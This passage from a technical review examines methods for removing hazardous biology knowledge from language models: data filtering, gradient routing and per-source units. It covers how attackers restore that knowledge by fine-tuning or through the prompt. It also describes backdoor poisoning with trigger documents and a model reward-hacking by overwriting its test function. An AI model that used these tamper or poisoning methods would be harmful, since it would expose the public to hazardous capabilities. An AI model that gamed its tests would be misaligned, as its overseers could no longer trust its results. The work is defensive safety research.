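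These token counts are far below the 85 million that the weakly filtered Wikipedia model needed, but the figures aren't comparable. In the Wikipedia experiment, the attacker had to match a model trained on the same kind of biology article as the test. The unfiltered model in *DETER* learned medicine from educational web pages, so a filtered model briefly trained on PubMed papers could match it mostly by learning their style and vocabulary.

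The twentyfold figure also applies only to that loss. When the attack continued to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens (about 16 million), the token-filtered models caught up with the suppressed ones on medical questions. So suppression seems to delay the return of useful medical knowledge by less than the table implies.

Label errors could hurt this method in two ways. A missed medical document stays in the ordinary training text, and suppression offsets what the model learns from it only if the effect carries over from the flagged documents. There is some evidence that it does, since medical performance fell on text and questions from outside the suppressed set. A wrongly flagged document may do more harm than it would under filtering or SGTM, because the model trains against its contents instead of just not learning them. *DETER* didn't vary the classifier's quality, and it leaves a comparison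 with SGTM to future work.

### Removing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proved that removing all information about a subject from a model does not guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to put it back. They measured information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing does not help to predict another. Their proof covers both the information in a model's parameters about the removed data and the information in its internal activity about the right answers.

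One of their examples is small enough to work through. A model receives an input $x$ that is either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is $x$ itself. The model outputs $ax$, and the developer releases it with $a=0$. Its output is then always 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is

$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2,$$

and its gradient at $a=0$ is −1. One step of gradient descent with step size 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the model is perfect. All the information was missing, but the model was in exactly the right state to learn it.

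Suppose instead that the model outputs $abx$. If it is released with $a=0$ and $b=1$, one step of gradient descent again recovers the removed knowledge. If it is released with $a=0$ and $b=0$, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes either parameter. The two releases produce identical outputs and contain equally little information, but this attack works only on the first.

The units that SGTM deletes resemble the second release. Their incoming and outgoing weights are both zero, so with the usual activation functions ordinary fine-tuning can't restore them. This gives little protection, because an attacker can train the shared parameters on the subject, and the ablation doesn't limit how fast those learn.

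Rosati and colleagues also retested O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models by training them on hazardous-biology questions for 293 steps, with and without rescaling some parts of the transformer. This rescaling doesn't change any of the model's outputs, but it changes how far each training step moves the model. The table shows average accuracy over three runs and the median number of steps to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions.

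| | Training questions | Held-out questions | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance after allowing for scaling, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. An attacker would use the fastest version of each model. When those versions are compared, the filtered model was still 6 points worse on held-out questions, although results varied by about 5 points between runs, so the difference could be chance. Accuracy on the training questions is weaker evidence of regained knowledge because it can rise through memorisation. The rescaling argument is exact only for plain gradient descent, and other optimizers need their own analysis.

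Still, the result is a problem for anyone who treats a slow fine-tuning run as a guarantee. The figure of 92 million tokens for SGTM comes from one attack on one version of the model, and a different optimizer or scaling might need fewer. Rosati and colleagues stress that removing information can still be useful, but they rule out any guarantee of slow recovery based only on missing information. This applies to SGTM's low leakage as much as to a perfect filter.

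### Information supplied in the prompt

A user can also restore missing knowledge without training by putting it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models have this weakness, and SGTM models probably do too, though Shilov and colleagues did not test this. Both methods leave the model able to read an unfamiliar document, follow its reasoning and answer questions about it. The developer wants to keep these general skills, which the shared parameters learn from all kinds of harmless text.

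Better labels wouldn't prevent this, because even a model trained with a perfect filter can read a page pasted into its prompt. SGTM's tolerance of missed labels therefore gives it no advantage here. Removal probably reduces how much the model can do with the page, because technical documents assume background knowledge. A model without knowledge of virology might repeat a protocol accurately but fail to notice an error in it.

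The filter's details may matter more. Rathi and Radford point out that a model whose token filter leaves medical tokens visible as context might still learn useful representations of them. If so, it should make better use of pasted medical text than a model trained with those tokens replaced by placeholders.

When people can use a model only through the developer's own service, putting the removed information in the prompt may be easier than retraining, since it doesn't require access to the parameters. The developer can at least run a classifier over what users submit. Open-weight models have no such check, and anyone who already has the relevant documents can put them in the prompt without building a dataset or training the model. Shilov and colleagues therefore present SGTM as one layer of protection among several.

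## Errors that are not random, and larger models

All the experiments that delete labels choose the missed text at random. Real classifiers systematically miss some kinds of text, so two classifiers with the same recall can miss very different text.

### Equal recall, different gaps

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 hazardous documents, 100 on each of ten subtopics of virology, and two classifiers each have a recall of 90%. One misses 10 documents on every subtopic. The other misses all 100 documents on one subtopic and none on the rest, perhaps because its training examples didn't cover that subtopic.

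The two-parameter model of absorption gives a rough idea of what would happen next. We treat each subtopic as a single fact unconnected to the others, and assume that every missed document goes into the unlabelled stream. The table shows how much of each fact the released model keeps, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| | 10 missed on every subtopic | All 100 missed on the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, first nine subtopics | 0.65 | 0 |
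| Filtering, tenth subtopic | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Filtering, average | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Masking, first nine subtopics | 0.06 | 0 |
| Masking, tenth subtopic | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Masking, average | 0.06 | 0.05 |

With random misses, there are nine flagged documents for every missed one, so the shared parameter learns little. With the blind spot, no flagged document covers the tenth subtopic, so the two parameters learn it equally and ablation deletes only half of it. If the shared parameter learned ten times as fast from each missed document, as it might in a real network, the model after ablation would keep about 0.5 of each fact with random misses and 0.91 of the tenth fact with the blind spot.

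This does not show in the averages, which are nearly the same for masking with both classifiers and much better for filtering with the blind spot than without it. Someone who wants to misuse the model may need only one subtopic, so a single forget loss for the whole subject could look reassuring even when the model has learned the tenth subtopic well.

Real subtopics overlap because much of what a paper on one virus teaches, such as how to grow cells or read a genome, applies to other viruses. The removable parameters would have learned those methods from the nine flagged subtopics and could absorb them from papers on the tenth. A filtered model would learn the same methods from the 100 missed papers and could apply them to all ten subtopics. Masking should therefore still beat filtering, but its advantage should shrink as the missed subtopic differs more from the flagged ones.

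This is a prediction, since nobody appears to have pretrained language models with the labels missing by subtopic. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether GRAM's advantage with missing labels persists beyond the conditions they studied. The prediction would be easy to test on the children's stories, which come sorted into 48 topics. Researchers could treat several related topics as forget data, hide every label on one of them, and compare the result with hiding the same number of labels at random.

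### Subjects that nobody flagged

The Wikipedia experiment was close to an accidental version of this test. Medicine, chemistry and the environment border on biology, but nobody flagged articles on them when training the SGTM model. If the developer had wanted those subjects removed too, this would have been equivalent to a classifier missing all of them. The compute penalty on these subjects was 7% with the weak filter and 38% with SGTM.

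So absorption reached well beyond the flagged subject but left most of the neighbouring knowledge in place. The comparison is rough. A missed branch of virology would probably resemble the flagged text more than chemistry resembles biology, so absorption might work better there. On the other hand, part of the 38% comes from adjacent articles that are really about biology.

When Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology words, the loss also stayed high on virology words they had not routed. This result seems more encouraging, but it may not extend to missed subtopics. The unrouted words appear in the same papers as the routed ones, often in the same sentences, whereas documents on a missed subtopic might contain few of the flagged words.

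### Wrong labels and missing labels

A blind spot harms SGTM more when the classifier confidently labels the missed text harmless, because text with that label never reaches the removable parameters. In the random case above, masking leaves 0.06 of each fact if the missed documents are unlabelled, but 0.65, the same as filtering, if they are confidently labelled harmless.

A classifier trained without examples of a subtopic may well give documents on that subtopic very low scores instead of borderline ones. If a developer fills the harmless stream with the lowest-scoring text, much of the missed subtopic could end up there. Shilov and colleagues instead drew the stream at random from the unflagged Wikipedia articles, so it should contain only about a tenth of the missed text. Choosing text by its origin, such as court records or children's fiction, might be safer still. But the shared parameters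 would then not be trained to handle ordinary biology without the removable ones, so ablation might do more damage to the model's performance on biology.

Leaving out the harmless stream altogether is also risky. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) tested a form of gradient masking in which the reserved units stayed active on all text. The rest of the network came to depend on those units, and removing them did more damage the longer the model had trained.

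GRAM has a similar weakness. In the experiments on virology and the other technical subjects, core text switched on one randomly chosen module 20% of the time. With four modules, a virology paper wrongly labelled as core would switch on the virology module only about 5% of the time. The test with half the labels deleted included no wrong labels, so it did not measure this weakness.

Ghosal and colleagues came closest to testing wrong labels, in an experiment on their own method for stopping a model from reciting text that appears many times in its training data. Each text's identifier determines which 30% of a pool of hidden units are active when the model trains on that text. Those units tend to store what is specific to the text, and the researchers switch off the whole pool after training. In a small-scale test, they repeated 100 children's stories 128 times each, alongside 20,000 stories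 that appeared once, and sometimes gave a repeated story the wrong identifier. The method still isolated the repeated stories when the identifier was wrong 10% of the time, but worked less well at 50%.

The 10% figure does not establish the error rate that SGTM can tolerate. The errors were random, so every story still had its correct identifier about nine times in ten. A story that always had the same wrong identifier would probably cause no trouble in this design, because it would still collect in a consistent set of units. In SGTM, by contrast, a hazardous document that always has the wrong label is the worst case.

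Wrong labels can also remove legitimate knowledge. If a classifier flags most articles on vaccines, absorption should also draw in what the unflagged ones teach, and ablation would delete nearly all of it. A filtered model would still learn from the unflagged articles, so systematic false positives should do more damage under masking than under filtering. The bilingual experiment shows no sign of this, since SGTM's disadvantage on English shrank as the labels got worse, but its false positives were random, so the wrongly flagged English stories were no more alike than any others.

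### One set of units for each source

A later method, NULLs, extends the same idea from repeated text to whole sources. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a separate source. Each MLP layer had 500 hidden units that were always active and a pool of 8,000 others, and each article used 100 units from the pool. To remove an article, the developer keeps that article's units inactive.

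Ghosal and colleagues measured what happens to facts that appear in more than one article, though they did not test wrong source labels. Without an article's units, the model lost most of the facts that only that article contained and kept those that also appeared in other articles. This suits someone who wants to remove a single article, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to remove a hazardous fact, because every unflagged document that repeats the fact helps keep it in the model.

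Their standard of success is also different. They succeed if they match a model retrained without the article, which amounts to data filtering with the same labels. SGTM and GRAM have to outperform that filtering to be useful when labels are missing.

NULLs could still help with a blind spot that a developer discovers after training. In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues sorted web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning, gave each cluster its own set of units, and added the seven Harry Potter books as another source. With the books' units off, the model had about as little knowledge of the books as a model that had never trained on them, and it relearned them at about the same rate. A developer could in principle switch off a hazardous cluster that nobody had flagged before training. SGTM and GRAM can't do this, because they reserve parameters only for subjects chosen in advance. But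 this would work only if the missed text fell mostly into a few clusters, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open what to do when a request doesn't match any predefined source.

### Labels that follow the wrong feature

Labels can also be systematically wrong because they track something that accompanies the target rather than the target itself. In 2026 one researcher had this problem when trying to use gradient routing almost without labelled examples. The model was learning to solve programming problems by trial and error, and could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its code. The researcher averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between honest and cheating solutions across about 20 pairs, which gave a "steering vector", a direction that should point from honesty towards cheating. Solutions that scored high along this direction updated an adapter that the researcher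 later removed.

At first, this reduced cheating from about a third of the test problems to none. But a vector made from text about vampires and werewolves worked just as well. To save time, the researcher had inserted ready-made cheating solutions into the training data, and almost any meaningful vector could separate these from the model's own solutions.

Once the model produced all the solutions itself, the vectors were poor classifiers. No vector made without true labels scored above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale that weights precision more heavily than recall, and full training runs confirmed that these scores were too low for routing. A vector fitted to the true labels reached 0.69. Since no vector succeeded under realistic conditions, the experiment doesn't show how much precision would have been enough.

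Text classifiers could make the same kind of mistake by learning the style of scientific papers along with their subject. They would then miss the same virology in forum posts or lecture notes. The removable parameters might also respond partly to style, which would make them less active on the text the classifier missed. Roland and colleagues' test with half the labels deleted could not reveal this problem, because the unlabelled virology papers came from the same repository as the labelled ones.

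### Does a fixed number of missed documents suffice?

As training corpora grow, a classifier with constant recall misses more documents. How much this matters depends on whether the rest of the text dilutes their effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found almost no dilution when the documents were a deliberate attack. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

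The pattern held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples they needed.

Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models need increasingly accurate classifiers to get the same protection from filtering. If this is taken literally and 250 missed documents could teach a hazardous subject, the classifier would need a recall of 99.975% on a corpus with a million hazardous documents and 99.9975% on one with ten million.

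Existing filters fall far short of that and still work. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list flagged about 35 million pretraining documents. If 11% of those were really hazardous and the list caught 98% of all hazardous documents, it missed roughly 77,000. The model trained on the remaining text still scored no better than chance on the cloze version of the hazardous-knowledge test. If the list missed more documents than that, the result is even stronger evidence that an imperfect filter can work.

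The difference probably lies in what the model has to learn. It can learn the same simple rule from every poisoned document, and ordinary text never contains the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the rule. Virology consists of thousands of facts and methods, and the model can learn only a few of them from one missed paper. Souly and colleagues studied a narrow set of behaviours and left open whether more complex ones need more data.

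The number of missed documents per fact is therefore a better guide than the total. The inference still gets the direction right by that measure, because if a corpus grows tenfold and the classifier's recall stays the same, the model trains on about ten times as many missed documents about each fact. Blind spots make this worse by concentrating the misses. The trigger result is most worrying for a short, self-contained secret, such as one crucial step in a procedure, if a few hundred missed documents all repeat it, and is much weaker evidence about a whole field.

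The trigger experiments also give little support to Shilov and colleagues' worry that very capable models could learn from a few missed documents. One hundred documents were not enough to teach the 13-billion-parameter model the trigger, though they might have been if it learned much faster than smaller models. The larger model was also trained on more clean text, which could in theory have cancelled out such an advantage, but when Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size, the attack worked about equally well. Their largest model is still small by current standards, and learning a trigger is a poor test of how quickly a model learns science.

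### Falling further behind while still improving

The finding that filtering becomes more effective with scale is compatible with the claim that larger models need better filters. Effectiveness is measured relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, but the danger depends on what the filtered model can do.

Roland and colleagues' filtered models show how much these two measures can differ. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell from 0.67 at 50 million parameters to 0.42 at 5 billion. But the larger model had 100 times as many parameters and trained on about 100 times as much text, so its full training run took roughly 10,000 times as much computation. So 42% of the larger run is still more than 6,000 times as much computation as 67% of the smaller one, and the larger filtered model was therefore far better at predicting text on the removed subjects.

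The labels in that experiment were complete, so the improvement must have come from the core text rather than from missed documents, and a more accurate classifier would not have prevented it. A developer worried about a fixed level of dangerous capability may therefore need stronger safeguards as models grow, even if the labels are perfect and the filter's relative effect keeps increasing, and missed documents would add to the problem.

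Some evidence suggests that knowledge is easier to separate inside larger networks. SGTM's leakage fell as models grew, and Ghosal and colleagues found that removing repeated stories from larger models did less damage to general performance. However, the leakage tests deleted labels at random and used models with at most 64 million parameters, and the largest GRAM model trained with missing labels had 400 million parameters.

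Nobody knows how model size affects the absorption of a subtopic that the classifier missed entirely. Larger models might rely on more general features, which text on the missed subtopic would also activate. Or they might distinguish subtopics more finely, so that the removable parameters respond only to the flagged ones. A first experiment would be to hide the labels of one story topic and repeat the test at several model sizes.
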